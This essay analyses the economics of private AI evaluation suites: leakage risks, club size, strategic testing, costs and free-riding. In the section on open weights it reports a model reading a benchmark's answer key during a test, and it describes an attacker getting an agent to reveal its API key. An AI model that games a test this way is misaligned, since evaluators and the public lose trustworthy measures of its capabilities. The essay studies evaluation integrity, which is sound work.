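Keeping a score confidential makes it useless to buyers and regulators, but the evaluation can still improve safety. A developer that quietly strengthens its protections after a bad result makes the public safer. If it does nothing, outsiders don't know there is anything to object to. SecureBio's rules offer a compromise by letting developers ask it to remove confidential business information from a public report, but giving them no authority to hide unfavorable findings.

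When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can test the model without the developer's permission. The evaluator can still withhold the tasks, so they remain a club good. The tasks may even be easier to protect, because the evaluator can run the model on its own machines and send the developer nothing. This does not help if the model can find the answers itself. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence*, the open-weight model Kimi K3 downloaded a benchmark's files during a test and read the answer key.

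Open weights also let a government or a business customer pay for a test without the developer's cooperation. The developer can then read the published result for free.

**A suite that a developer built for itself** is a club good with a single member. It looks like a private good because the developer excludes everyone else, but other developers could use the same tasks with little loss to the first, as long as nobody leaked them. Hess and Ostrom warn against confusing the nature of a good with the way people own it. A swimming pool, for example, can serve many families even if one family keeps it for itself.

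Keeping a suite private can be wasteful. If five developers each spend $2 million on similar virology tests, they pay $10 million for work that one shared suite might have done for little more than $2 million. Esposito and Zhang describe similar duplication among businesses that use AI systems. Each pays for its own red-teaming, human review and monitoring after deployment, without adding to a shared stock of tests. The extra spending provides some protection, because a leak from one suite leaves the other four intact, and independent tests can reveal one another's mistakes.

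### Objections to the description

Tasks are information, which is easy to copy unless somebody hides it. One could therefore argue that a private suite is a public good that its owner has made artificially scarce, and that "club good" describes only the owner's policy.

But exclusion always takes some effort. Swimming pools need fences, and Hess and Ostrom count secrecy among the ways to exclude people from an idea. More importantly, a private suite differs from most club goods because its validity as a test depends on the owner's choice to exclude people. If a television company stops charging for a film, more people can watch it and the film is as good as before. But once an evaluator publishes its live tasks, nobody is left with a test that developers have not seen.

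The objection is stronger when an evaluator withholds material it could safely publish, such as a general description of what its test measures or retired tasks that are not hazardous. Calling this material a club good does not justify keeping it secret.

"Club" is also an odd word for something whose largest beneficiaries are not members. In Buchanan's theory, members choose a club's size by weighing their own costs and benefits, so they may keep it much smaller than would be best for everyone else. Suppose a developer offers $50,000 to have its model tested, but the added risk of a leak would cost the existing members $80,000. The members would turn the developer away, even if the test would spare outsiders $1 million in expected harm.

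The benefit to other people is a good reason not to leave the whole bill to a club, but it doesn't change what kind of good the tasks are. A private school can turn away children whose parents don't pay, even though the wider community also gains from their education. Similarly, an evaluator can withhold its tasks from a developer even if many other people would benefit from the test. Withholding them pressures a developer to pay only if it wants to be tested, and some developers would rather be excluded.

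## How many users can a suite have before it loses its validity?

No fixed number of users makes a private suite invalid. How long it stays valid depends on how likely each user is to cause a leak, how often the evaluator tests each developer's models, and how much a developer learns from each test. In an illustrative club where each member has a 5% chance of leaking the tasks, each member benefits most when there are six users, while the total benefit to all users peaks at 19 or 20. If the public also relies on the scores and nobody notices a leak, the best number can fall to about eight.

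### How tasks leak

The risk from logged requests grows with each additional user, because each closed model's developer receives the questions. ARC Prize has sent ARC-AGI's 120 semi-private tasks to commercial models, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges some risk that they will leak. Another 120 tasks, used for final competition scoring, remain fully private. ARC Prize also requires every company whose models it tests to agree to retain no data, but an evaluator that relies on such agreements depends on every company to keep its promise.

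Staff can leak tasks by accident or on purpose. METR checks the backgrounds of new employees, rehearses awkward questions with them in mock conversations, and keeps a log of slips and near misses. Its policy covers risks as ordinary as a revealing event name on a meeting-room display. The risk of leaks by staff depends more on how many people handle the tasks than on how many developers use them.

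Outsiders can also break in. METR (2026) described two security incidents from that year. In one, in March, an attacker found an application that a METR researcher was running on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the application's AI-written code had silently switched off the login check. The attacker asked an AI agent on the server for its API key, a password that lets software use a company's models, and over three weeks used about $600,000 in credits that the model developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice partly because its own evaluations use so much computing power.

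In May, attackers used AI agents to help probe METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer exposed unpublished evaluation data, including some sensitive model output METR had stored there by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. METR believes the attackers never discovered it and that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident. The attackers seem to have wanted money, and perhaps access to advanced models, rather than test tasks. But transcripts contain tasks, so a similar bug could expose part of a private suite even to attackers who weren't looking for it.

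Finally, scores themselves reveal information. In an extreme case, a contestant submits answers to 100 hidden yes-or-no questions and receives an exact score each time. By changing one answer per submission and watching whether the score rises or falls, the contestant can recover the whole answer key in at most 101 submissions. A developer cannot do this if it never sees the questions and the evaluator runs the model, but it can still fit its models to the hidden tasks by repeatedly keeping whichever version scores better.

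### A test that developers cannot predict

Developers can also adapt to the kinds of task in a suite without learning any of the answers. In *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper for NeurIPS 2026, Truong, Wang and colleagues analyze this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score. The developer then builds a model. Finally, the evaluator makes any random draw it announced and publishes the score. The developer wants a high score, while the evaluator wants the model to do well on everything that matters to society, including tasks the evaluator has never thought of.

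Suppose society cares about a model's coding ability and its safety in chemistry and virology, but the evaluator has tasks only for coding and chemistry. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer's work on virology won't improve the model's score. Truong and colleagues prove that whenever a fixed, published test omits some tasks, there are social priorities under which the developer will build the wrong model. Their proof uses a missing task important enough to outweigh everything on the test. This is a worst case, and a fixed test can still work well if the skills it rewards carry over to the ones it leaves out.

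Now suppose the evaluator keeps its list of tasks secret and draws one at random. The developer has to guess what might be on the list. Its best strategy is to maximize its average performance over all the tasks it considers possible, with more weight on the more likely ones. If it thinks the list may include virology, it will work on virology, even if the evaluator has no such task.

This works better the more closely the developer's guesses match society's priorities. Truong and colleagues measure the mismatch by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of weights. If society weights the three areas at 50%, 25% and 25%, and the developer expects 50%, 30% and 20%, the distance is 0.05. The shortfall is how much worse the developer's model is for society than the best possible model. It is at most 4B times the distance, where B is the largest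 possible difference between two models' scores on any task. If scores run from 0 to 100, B is 100 and the shortfall is at most 20 points.

If an evaluator employs no virologists, the random draw can encourage a developer to work on virology only while the developer wrongly believes the evaluator can test it. A developer that knows about the gap can safely ignore the subject, even if the list is secret. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that developers' beliefs are not always measurable or consistent. An evaluator could preserve the incentive by not revealing which areas it cannot test, but the public would then know less about what a good score means.

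Tests for dangerous capabilities complicate the game, because a developer may prefer a low score to a high one. The argument still applies if "doing well" means behaving safely, for example by refusing to help with a weapon. A developer that can predict the test could train its model to refuse only the requests it expects, whereas an unpredictable test gives it more reason to make the model refuse dangerous requests in general.

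### What repeated tests give away

A score based on a single random task is very noisy. If the evaluator averages the results of k random tasks, the variance of the score is about σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of the model's scores across the whole list. This approximation holds when the list is much longer than k. If the standard deviation across tasks is 40 percentage points, the standard deviation of the average is 10 points with 16 tasks and 5 points with 64.

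Drawing more tasks makes the score steadier but also tells the developer more. In the repeated version of the game, the developer learns which tasks the evaluator used in each round and updates its guesses. Truong and colleagues assume that these guesses match society's priorities at the start and carry as much weight as |F| observations, where |F| is the number of tasks that exist. After t rounds the developer has seen kt tasks, so its guesses rest on those tasks to the extent of kt/(kt + |F|). The distance between its guesses and society's priorities cannot exceed that fraction, which gives an upper limit on the shortfall:

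4B × kt/(kt + |F|)

With 400 possible tasks and four per round, ten rounds reveal 40 tasks, and the shortfall is at most about 0.36B. The shortfall can never exceed B, because no task can separate two models by more than that. The formula therefore stops being informative when it reaches B, at kt = |F|/3. With 400 tasks, this happens in the 34th round at four tasks per round, or in the fifth at 32 per round. The formula's bound is somewhat loose, since a tighter version of the same proof would replace 4B with 2B and stay informative until kt reached |F|.

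Past that point, the proof no longer guarantees anything, though the test has not necessarily failed. The formula also shows why counting users can be misleading. A developer that submits a new model every three months, with 32 tasks each time, would pass the |F|/3 mark in little over a year, even as the club's only member. Ten such developers would each take just as long if they kept what they learned to themselves, but would reach the mark in the first round if they shared it.

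An evaluator can counter this by looking for gaps in the test's coverage, for instance through users' complaints, and adding tasks to fill them. In each round of the game, it shifts a fraction ρ of the test toward a newly discovered gap, so some of what the developer learned goes out of date. The shortfall eventually shrinks to a level that depends on how closely the corrections match society's priorities. Drawing new tasks from the same narrow list does not have this effect, because the developer can still learn which subjects the list covers.

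### An experiment with simulated developers

Truong and colleagues tested these ideas with data from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They used the results of 48 AI models on 13,542 questions to estimate how much each question depended on eight underlying skills, and built a pool of 400 tasks from these. The simulated evaluator knew about only four of the skills and could use 90 of the tasks. The simulated developer had a fixed budget to divide among all eight skills, so spending more on one left less for the others.

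They first compared a published test with a secret random draw in a single round. Publishing more tasks did not help society beyond a certain point, because they all tested the same four skills. Under the random draw, a developer that knew about all eight skills and could practice on enough tasks came close to building the best possible model for society. The advantage shrank when the developer knew about fewer skills, because a secret test can only draw on knowledge the developer already has, even if the evaluator lacks it.

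The second experiment ran for 200 rounds. Without corrections, the shortfall kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator used more tasks per round. With a correction rate of 10% or 20%, it rose at first and then fell. Truong and colleagues also added up the shortfall over all 200 rounds for many combinations of sample size and correction rate. The levels marked on their map of these totals run from 0.087 to 7.8, and the total was highest for evaluators that used many tasks and rarely made corrections. They observe that many real benchmarks publish everything and update infrequently.

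They also derived a formula for the number of tasks that best balances noise against leakage. It gave about 10 tasks per round at a correction rate of 1%, and about 12 at 10%. In the simulation, the best numbers were 3 and 34 respectively, although a wide range did almost equally well at 10%. The formula is therefore a rough guide at most. The simulated developers also behave as the theory assumes, so the experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but it doesn't show that real companies respond to it.

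### How many scores a hidden set can survive

Other researchers have studied how often people can reuse a holdout set if they see each result before deciding what to try next. Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the danger with random data. They generated 10,000 records for training and 10,000 for the holdout set, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst kept only the attributes whose relationship to the label pointed the same way in both sets, then picked the 500 that seemed most closely related to the label in the training data. A classifier built from these attributes scored over 63% on the same holdout set.

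Their remedy, the reusable holdout, puts an algorithm between the analyst and the holdout set. The algorithm compares each result on the training data with the holdout result. If the two are close, it returns only the training result, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it stops returning results. In the experiment with random data, this kept the analyst from overfitting, and the reported accuracy was off by no more than about four percentage points.

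*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes an algorithm for which the safe number of uses grows roughly as the square of the number of items in the holdout set, so doubling the set would allow about four times as many uses. The algorithm compares each result on the holdout set with the same result on the training data. Only results that differ too much count toward the limit, and the algorithm can answer far more questions on which the two agree. Evaluators of AI models usually have no access to the training data, but the proof also works with other estimates, so they could use scores on published sample tasks instead.

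However, the mathematical guarantee is of little use for small suites. Suppose an evaluator wants 100 answers that are all within 10 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence and the smallest budget, one. Dwork and colleagues' theorem then requires about 1.4 million holdout items, while the virology test described earlier has 322. In their experiment, the algorithm prevented overfitting with much looser settings than the proof requires, but an evaluator using such settings would have no guarantee.

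Competitions need less information, because the organizers mainly want to know which entry is best. The Ladder, an algorithm Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt introduced in 2015, therefore announces a new score only when an entry beats the previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise the contestant learns only that the entry was not a clear improvement. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, gives the error in the best score as at most proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where n is the number of hidden items and k is now the number of entries.

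The number of entries has little effect on this limit on the error. With 1,000 hidden items, going from 100 entries to 10,000 raises it by only about 12%. The number of items matters much more, though halving the error takes eight times as many. Hardt's improved version adds random noise, and its error shrinks roughly as 1/n^0.4, where n is the number of items, so halving it takes between five and six times as many.

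An evaluator of dangerous capabilities could borrow the idea by reporting only whether a model is clearly more capable than any it has tested before. That would warn the public about a new danger while revealing little about the tasks. But such a report would not show whether a developer's latest model is safer than its previous one, and a developer with a weaker model would pay for a test and learn almost nothing.

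In practice, hidden sets have lasted better than the worst-case theory suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions, where contestants repeatedly checked their progress against one hidden set and organizers used another only once, for the final ranking. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* offers an explanation based on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark. Different models tend to make the same mistakes, so testing another model reveals less about the hidden set than it would if the models were completely different. Both findings concern people trying to build better models, so they are weaker evidence about a company that deliberately tries to reconstruct a test.

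Repeated testing can also mislead people even when the tasks remain valid. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a site that ranked models by users' votes and let a few favored companies test several versions privately before publishing one result. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. An evaluator that draws tasks at random for each test faces the same problem. If each score has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best of ten independent tests of equally good models will be nearly 8 points too high on average. Such an evaluator therefore has to limit the number of attempts or report all of them.

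### The best size for a club

The club model from the first section can combine the savings from sharing with the danger of leaks. In this illustrative example, a suite costs $6 million a year, which the members split equally, and a valid test is worth $4 million a year to each member. Each member has a probability p of leaking the tasks during the year, and a single leak makes the suite worthless to everyone. If leaks are independent, a suite with N members stays intact with probability (1 − p)^N. Each member's expected net benefit, in millions of dollars, is

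4(1 − p)^N − 6/N

The first term falls as the club grows, because the suite is more likely to leak. The second also falls, because more members share the cost. With p at 5%, the results are:

| Members | Chance that the suite stays intact | Cost per member ($ million) | Net benefit per member ($ million) | Total net benefit to members ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 6.00 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
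| 3 | 86% | 2.00 | 1.43 | 4.29 |
| 6 | 74% | 1.00 | 1.94 | 11.64 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.60 | 1.79 | 17.95 |
| 20 | 36% | 0.30 | 1.13 | 22.68 |
| 40 | 13% | 0.15 | 0.36 | 14.56 |

Members do best in a club of six. A seventh would save each of them about $143,000 in fees but reduce the expected value of the test by about $147,000. The total benefit keeps rising until the club has 19 members and is the same with 20, because the twentieth member's expected $1.43 million from using the suite exactly equals the loss that the extra risk imposes on the other 19.

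The two answers differ because existing members ignore what a newcomer gains. The seventh member would gain $1.94 million, while the other six would lose about $4,000 each, or $25,000 together. A club that charges equal fees would still reject the seventh member. If it could charge newcomers an entry fee, the seventh could compensate the others and remain far better off, as could later applicants until the club had 19 members. Equal fees are one of Buchanan's simplifying assumptions, and here they keep the club much smaller than would be best for its users as a group.

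Better security allows a larger club. If p falls to 1%, the club size that is best for members rises from 6 to 13, and the size that maximizes total benefit is 99 or 100. One way to lower p is to run tests inside protected hardware. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the company could not see an outside evaluator's prompts in such a setup.

Leaks from the evaluator itself can raise the number of members that is best for the group. Suppose that, besides the 5% risk from each member, there is a 25% chance that staff or thieves expose the tasks, however many members there are. The suite is then worth less to everyone, so saving on fees matters relatively more, and the best number of members rises from six to eight. A badly run evaluator may therefore want more clients, even though its suite is less likely to stay valid.

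The example leaves out several important complications. Developers differ in how carefully they handle tasks, so a club should judge each applicant's risk instead of using one figure for all. Leaks may not be independent if several developers use the same contractor or cloud service. A leak may also spoil only some of the tasks, or benefit only one developer. Risk also accumulates over time. If six members each have a 5% chance of causing a leak every year, the suite has only a 21% chance of staying intact for five years, unless the evaluator pays to replace worn tasks.

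### When the public relies on the scores

So far the example counts only benefits to members. Suppose each valid result is also worth $10 million to outsiders, because it leads a developer to fix a dangerous model. The total benefit still peaks at 19 or 20 members, since the value of every valid result rises by the same amount. But stopping at six members now gives up much more benefit. A club of six produces a net benefit of about $56 million for members and outsiders combined, compared with $94 million for a club of 20.

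This assumes that a leaked suite merely stops being useful. If nobody notices the leak, regulators and customers may keep trusting meaningless scores and allow a dangerous model to spread. If each such score costs outsiders $10 million, the expected total benefit is greatest with eight members, at about $41 million, compared with $40 million for six. With 20 members, the expected harm exceeds the benefit by $34 million, because the suite will probably leak and the public will believe 20 worthless results.

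Public reliance on the scores can therefore be a reason to admit more developers or to keep them out, depending on whether the evaluator can detect a leak. If it detects leaks quickly and withdraws the affected scores, it can avoid most of the harm from false confidence and test many more models. If it cannot, the small club that members prefer, to protect their own investment, may also be close to what is best for everyone.

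## What does it cost to build a suite and keep it valid?

A set of expert-written questions can cost around $100,000 to build, and a suite of 100 long tasks for AI agents could plausibly cost over $2 million in its first year. The largest expense is often paying skilled people to attempt the tasks so the evaluator can measure how hard the tasks are. Models soon solve the tasks, so the evaluator has to keep paying for harder replacements, which cost more.

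An evaluation suite has six main costs: writing the tasks, checking them, timing skilled people on them, running the models, keeping the tasks secure and replacing those that are no longer useful. Evaluators rarely publish full accounts of their spending, so many of the figures are researchers' estimates.

### Writing and checking the tasks

GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost about $100,000, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal post by a METR researcher. The price shocked many academics in 2024. Tasks for agents usually take longer to write, because someone has to build the environment as well as write the question. *AgentSynth* (2025) puts the human labor behind OSWorld, which tests how well agents operate a computer, at about 4.4 hours for each of its 412 tasks. It puts TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, at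 3,000 hours for 175 tasks, or about 17 hours each.

*AgentSynth* values this labor at $2 to $25 an hour, so a 17-hour task costs at most $425. Specialists in virology or cyberattacks charge far more. METR assumed $150 an hour for skilled work in a 2026 study of the cost of AI research, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At that rate, the same task would cost about $2,600.

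Checking tasks can cost as much as writing them. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates the cost of expert review for GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations, at $566,296. The estimate assumes 30 tasks per occupation, five reviews per task and 109 minutes per review, at wages that average about $47 an hour. The figure is rough and probably too low. It leaves out the time spent writing the tasks, and the 109 minutes is how long reviewers took to judge a model's answer, not to check a new task.

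Even expensive tests can contain many mistakes. Digital Applied (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI audited the original problems in FrontierMath, its test of advanced mathematics, and found errors in 42% of them. Most of FrontierMath is unpublished, and outsiders can't report mistakes in problems they never see. The owner of a private suite therefore has to pay for checking that users of a public one might do for free.

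### Timing skilled people

A score of 60% on a new set of tasks means little unless the evaluator knows how hard the tasks are for people. METR therefore pays people with relevant skills to attempt its tasks and uses their times to calculate each model's time horizon. This is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

The METR researcher's post estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. That is more than $300 an hour, twice the rate in METR's study. Preparation adds to the cost. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose research experiments, recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience and paid each for 4 to 16 hours of reading before they started.

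Some of the money pays for human attempts that are later discarded. When METR timed people on one of its earlier suites, it kept 286 of about 460 attempts, discarding failures, attempts that broke the rules and attempts at tasks it did not use. According to one reply in *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, an online discussion from April 2026, human attempts for two of METR's suites took several researcher-years, and the set was still incomplete.

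An evaluator can save money by timing fewer people on each task, but the results become less reliable. METR's original analysis treated the average human time for each task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included, which widened the margins of error around models' time horizons by 14%. If the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A few timings per task may therefore be enough to follow a trend, but not to decide whether a model has crossed a fixed danger threshold.

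### Running the models and guarding the tasks

The cost of a run depends heavily on the model. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) estimates that a full run of its 77 tasks costs about $285 for Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 and $30,581 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which solved the most tasks. Between 83% and 99% of each model's cost came from tasks it never solved. For GPT-6 Astra, an unsolved task cost an average of $664 and a solved one $101. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities can't simply stop early to save this money, because a model that runs out of time may still have the capability.

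Shorter tasks are much cheaper. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or less than $2 each. It also reports that costs on identical tasks varied 33-fold, depending on how testers set up the agent.

Running a model with a given ability tends to get cheaper soon after the ability first appears, but an evaluator who waits for the lower price learns about dangers late. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by FAR.AI, suggests that testing new capabilities thoroughly and promptly may cost millions of dollars a year. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists a $600,000 computing grant in July 2026 that was not limited to one test.

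Security is the hardest cost to estimate. An evaluator needs protected computers, staff to maintain them and time to vet everyone who handles the tasks. Skimping on security can also be expensive, as METR found when an intruder used about $600,000 of its model credits.

Secrecy also makes it harder for evaluators to save money by reusing one another's work. Ghosh and colleagues (2026) note in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that existing tasks, environments and tools give builders a starting point. Evaluators can still share the software that runs and records a test while keeping its tasks private.

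### An illustrative budget

Suppose an evaluator wants 100 tasks that each take a skilled person 20 hours, and pays three people to attempt each one at $150 an hour. The attempts take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person, and cost

100 × 3 × 20 × $150 = $900,000

before anyone has written a task. The other amounts below are assumptions. Writing takes 40 hours per task and checking takes 10, both at $150 an hour. The evaluator tests ten models a year at $400 per task, close to GPT-6 Astra's average on *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, and spends $250,000 a year on security. It replaces half the tasks each year.

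| Cost | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| Checking | $150,000 | $75,000 |
| Timing skilled people | $900,000 | $450,000 |
| Running ten models | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Security | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| **Total** | **$2,300,000** | **$1,475,000** |

The total is in line with what Open Philanthropy, a large funder, expected to pay. In early 2025 it invited proposals for AI evaluation work, including tests difficult enough to challenge world-class experts for days that would measure catastrophic risks, and it expected most grants to be between $200,000 and $5 million.

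The timing figure could easily be too low. If an evaluator could use only 286 of every 460 attempts, and the rejected attempts took as long as the usable ones, collecting three usable times per task would cost about $1.4 million. A suite of short questions would cost far less because an expert can answer many of them in a day.

### Why replacement costs rise

Even if its tasks stay secret, a suite loses validity as the best models' capability, c, rises above the tasks' difficulty, θ. Esposito and Zhang define a suite's validity, B, as the weighted sum of how well each task distinguishes between models, and the random noise in a score is proportional to 1/B. If all the tasks are equally useful and half become too easy to distinguish between the best models, B halves and the noise doubles.

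In early 2026, METR's suite had 228 tasks, but 82 of them took people less than four minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of those, so they gave almost no information about the limits of its ability. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, but the upper confidence limit was 60 hours because the suite had too few tasks the model could not do.

METR had expanded the suite only that January, but its *February 2026 progress report* already called it nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost everything in it. A METR employee wrote in the April discussion that MirrorCode, a new set of long programming tasks, seemed to have become partly saturated while METR and Epoch AI were still developing it. The employee added that money was not the only obstacle to making long tasks.

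Esposito and Zhang write C(θ) for the lowest cost of producing a task of difficulty θ. A useful new task must have a difficulty of about c, the most the best models can manage, so replacing a worn-out task costs roughly C(c). If harder tasks cost more, the replacement cost rises as models improve. If C is also convex, each further step in difficulty raises that cost by more than the last. In the illustrative budget, if the replacement tasks took people 40 hours instead of 20, the cost of each later year would rise from $1,475,000 to $1,925,000, even with writing and checking costs unchanged.

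Esposito and Zhang assume this convexity and support it with pay data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average they earned 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. It remained large when Esposito and Zhang also adjusted for how long the tasks took.

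This supports the claim that people who can do the hardest work are scarce, but micro1 sells their labor and benefits if customers believe the claim. The data also cover AI training work, not just test writing. A pay gap between the hardest and easiest quarters of the work shows that pay rises with difficulty, but not that it rises at an increasing rate.

Longer tasks may raise costs more than higher wages. In the illustrative budget, raising pay by 28% would add $252,000 to the first-year cost of timing people, while doubling the length of the tasks would add $900,000.

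Rising costs would matter less if people were also willing to pay more for a good test. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, one speaker argues that if every other benchmark were saturated, the only team with a working benchmark could charge a huge premium, so benefits might rise along with costs. Another suggests judging spending on benchmarks as a share of AI companies' revenue. By that standard, a suite costing a few million dollars is cheap for the industry, although it may still be too expensive for the evaluator.

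### Can AI write the tasks?

AI has made some kinds of task cheap to write. *DRFLOW* (2026), which tests whether agents can work out a personalized series of steps for an office job, used GPT-5.2 to build its tasks for about $0.40 to $0.70 each. *EnactToM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reason about what others know, spent $0.74 on each candidate task but kept only about one in 13, so each finished task cost $9.70.

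AI can also help check tasks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found that having Claude Opus 4.7 audit a task cost about $0.60 on average, or $200 to $400 for a suite of 500 tasks. An evaluator could run such an audit before paying an expert to look at the tasks that seem faulty.

In the illustrative budget, writing tasks for $10 each would save $599,000, about a quarter of the first-year total. The evaluator would still pay $900,000 to time people on the tasks. METR is exploring whether AI can estimate how long a task would take a person, which could cut much of that expense. But errors in such estimates would affect every model's result, and the evaluator would still need to time some people to detect those errors.

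When tasks are cheap to write, most of the cost can come from running them. An agent run in *DRFLOW* costs $3 to $6 per task, several times the cost of writing it. An evaluator that generates thousands of extra tasks still has to pay to run models on them.

The evidence on quality is less encouraging for difficult tests. For Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers scored them. They considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached a level METR called "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so AI may soon help design such tests, even if an expert still has to choose and correct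 the ideas.

If an evaluator uses a commercial model to write tasks for a private suite, the model's developer receives those tasks before the first test. Running an open-weight model on the evaluator's own computers avoids this, but that model may be less capable. A task can also be unusually easy for the model that wrote it, or for related models trained on similar data. And if one model writes the tasks and a similar one checks them, both may miss the same mistakes.

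### Why a private producer spends too little

Cheaper tasks would not remove the gap between what a suite is worth to everyone and what its owner can earn from it. Let I be the amount invested in validity, B the resulting validity, V(B) its value to everyone and C(I) the cost of the investment. The best investment for society is the one at which

V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

The left side is the extra value from investing slightly more, and the right side is the extra cost. A private producer, who collects only the fraction α of the value, stops when

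α × V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

Suppose the producer invests the amount that is best for society. By the first equation, the extra value to everyone at that point equals C′(I), so the producer receives only αC′(I). The last dollar costs the producer more than it brings in, so the producer gains by cutting back. As investment falls, the extra value of each dollar rises and its extra cost does not, so the producer keeps cutting until the second equation holds at a lower level of investment. The argument requires that additional investment brings diminishing benefits and does not become cheaper as the total grows.

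For example, suppose investing I million dollars produces 8√I million dollars of value. The best investment for society is $16 million, which produces $32 million of value. A producer who captures half the value would invest $4 million, and one who captures a fifth would invest $640,000. If AI doubled what each dollar could buy, the best investment would rise to $32 million, but the producer with a half share would invest $8 million, still a quarter of the best amount.

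Nobody knows the real value of α, and Esposito and Zhang list measuring it as an open question. Their result also assumes that the producer cares only about its own return. A nonprofit or a government may value the benefit to outsiders and want to invest more, but it still needs funding.

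## How do developers and governments free-ride?

Developers free-ride by using tests and findings that others have paid for, and governments by relying on tests that other countries run. Excluding non-payers discourages this only if they would lose more by being excluded than by paying their share. Often they would not, because much of a test's value comes from knowledge that is public, and because a developer that fears a bad result may prefer to avoid the test. Developers and governments use tests they did not pay for, but there is little evidence about whether they would have paid if they had to.

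### A game with five developers

Suppose a suite costs $12 million and each of five developers would gain $4 million from it. Their combined gain would be $20 million, so the suite is worth building, but any developer that built it alone would lose $8 million. If all five split the cost equally, each would pay $2.4 million and have a net gain of $1.6 million.

Each developer can do even better by dropping out. If one refuses to pay, the other four would each pay $3 million and gain a net $1 million, so they may go ahead. The one that refused would then get the full $4 million benefit without paying. If a second drops out, the remaining three only break even. If a third drops out, the last two would lose $2 million each by going ahead, so nobody builds the suite.

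Excluding non-payers can solve the problem if they lose enough by it. If a non-payer loses the whole $4 million gain, paying $2.4 million is worthwhile. But suppose $3 million of each developer's gain comes from public knowledge, such as published findings about which dangers are appearing and which protections work. The evaluator can then withhold only the remaining $1 million, which might be the value of a detailed account of how the developer's own model failed. The table shows one developer's choice when the other four will pay for the suite either way.

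| What a non-payer loses | Net gain from paying ($ million) | Gain from refusing ($ million) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.6 | 4 | Refuse |
| The whole benefit | 1.6 | 0 | Pay |
| A quarter of the benefit | 1.6 | 3 | Refuse |

An equal share is generally worth paying only if it is no larger than the benefit a developer would lose by being excluded. With five developers, that benefit has to be at least $2.4 million, or 60% of the total benefit. If it is only $1 million, the club would need 12 members to bring the share down to that level. In the earlier example, where each member has a 5% chance of leaking the tasks in a year, a club of 12 has only a 54% chance of keeping them secret for the year. The evaluator could instead charge the five developers $1 million each and seek the other $7 million elsewhere.

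Buchanan expected small groups to solve such problems by bargaining, and five developers are a small group. If each promises to pay only when the other four do, a single refusal means no suite, so each gains $1.6 million by paying and nothing by refusing. But the promise is hard to believe, because if one developer refused, the other four would still gain by funding the suite without it.

### When one beneficiary pays for everyone

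A group can also get its suite if one member is willing to pay for it alone. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that this may happen when a member's own benefit from a shared good exceeds the entire cost. Suppose $14 million of the $20 million benefit goes to a leading developer and $1.5 million to each of the other four. The leader builds the suite for $12 million and gains $2 million, while the rest pay nothing, which Olson described as the small exploiting the great.

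The leader will still buy too little testing for the group as a whole. If another set of tasks costs $5 million and is worth $4 million to the leader and $500,000 to each of the four others, the group would gain $1 million from it. But the leader would lose $1 million by paying for the tasks alone, so it doesn't fund them.

Leading AI developers probably gain the most from an early warning, because their models reach new capabilities first. Their rivals can then learn from any results they publish. The UK AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Published test results for a leading closed model can therefore give makers of open-weight models several months' notice of what their own models may soon be able to do. It is unclear whether those makers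 use the notice to prepare protections, or spend less on their own tests because of it.

### Developers that would rather be excluded

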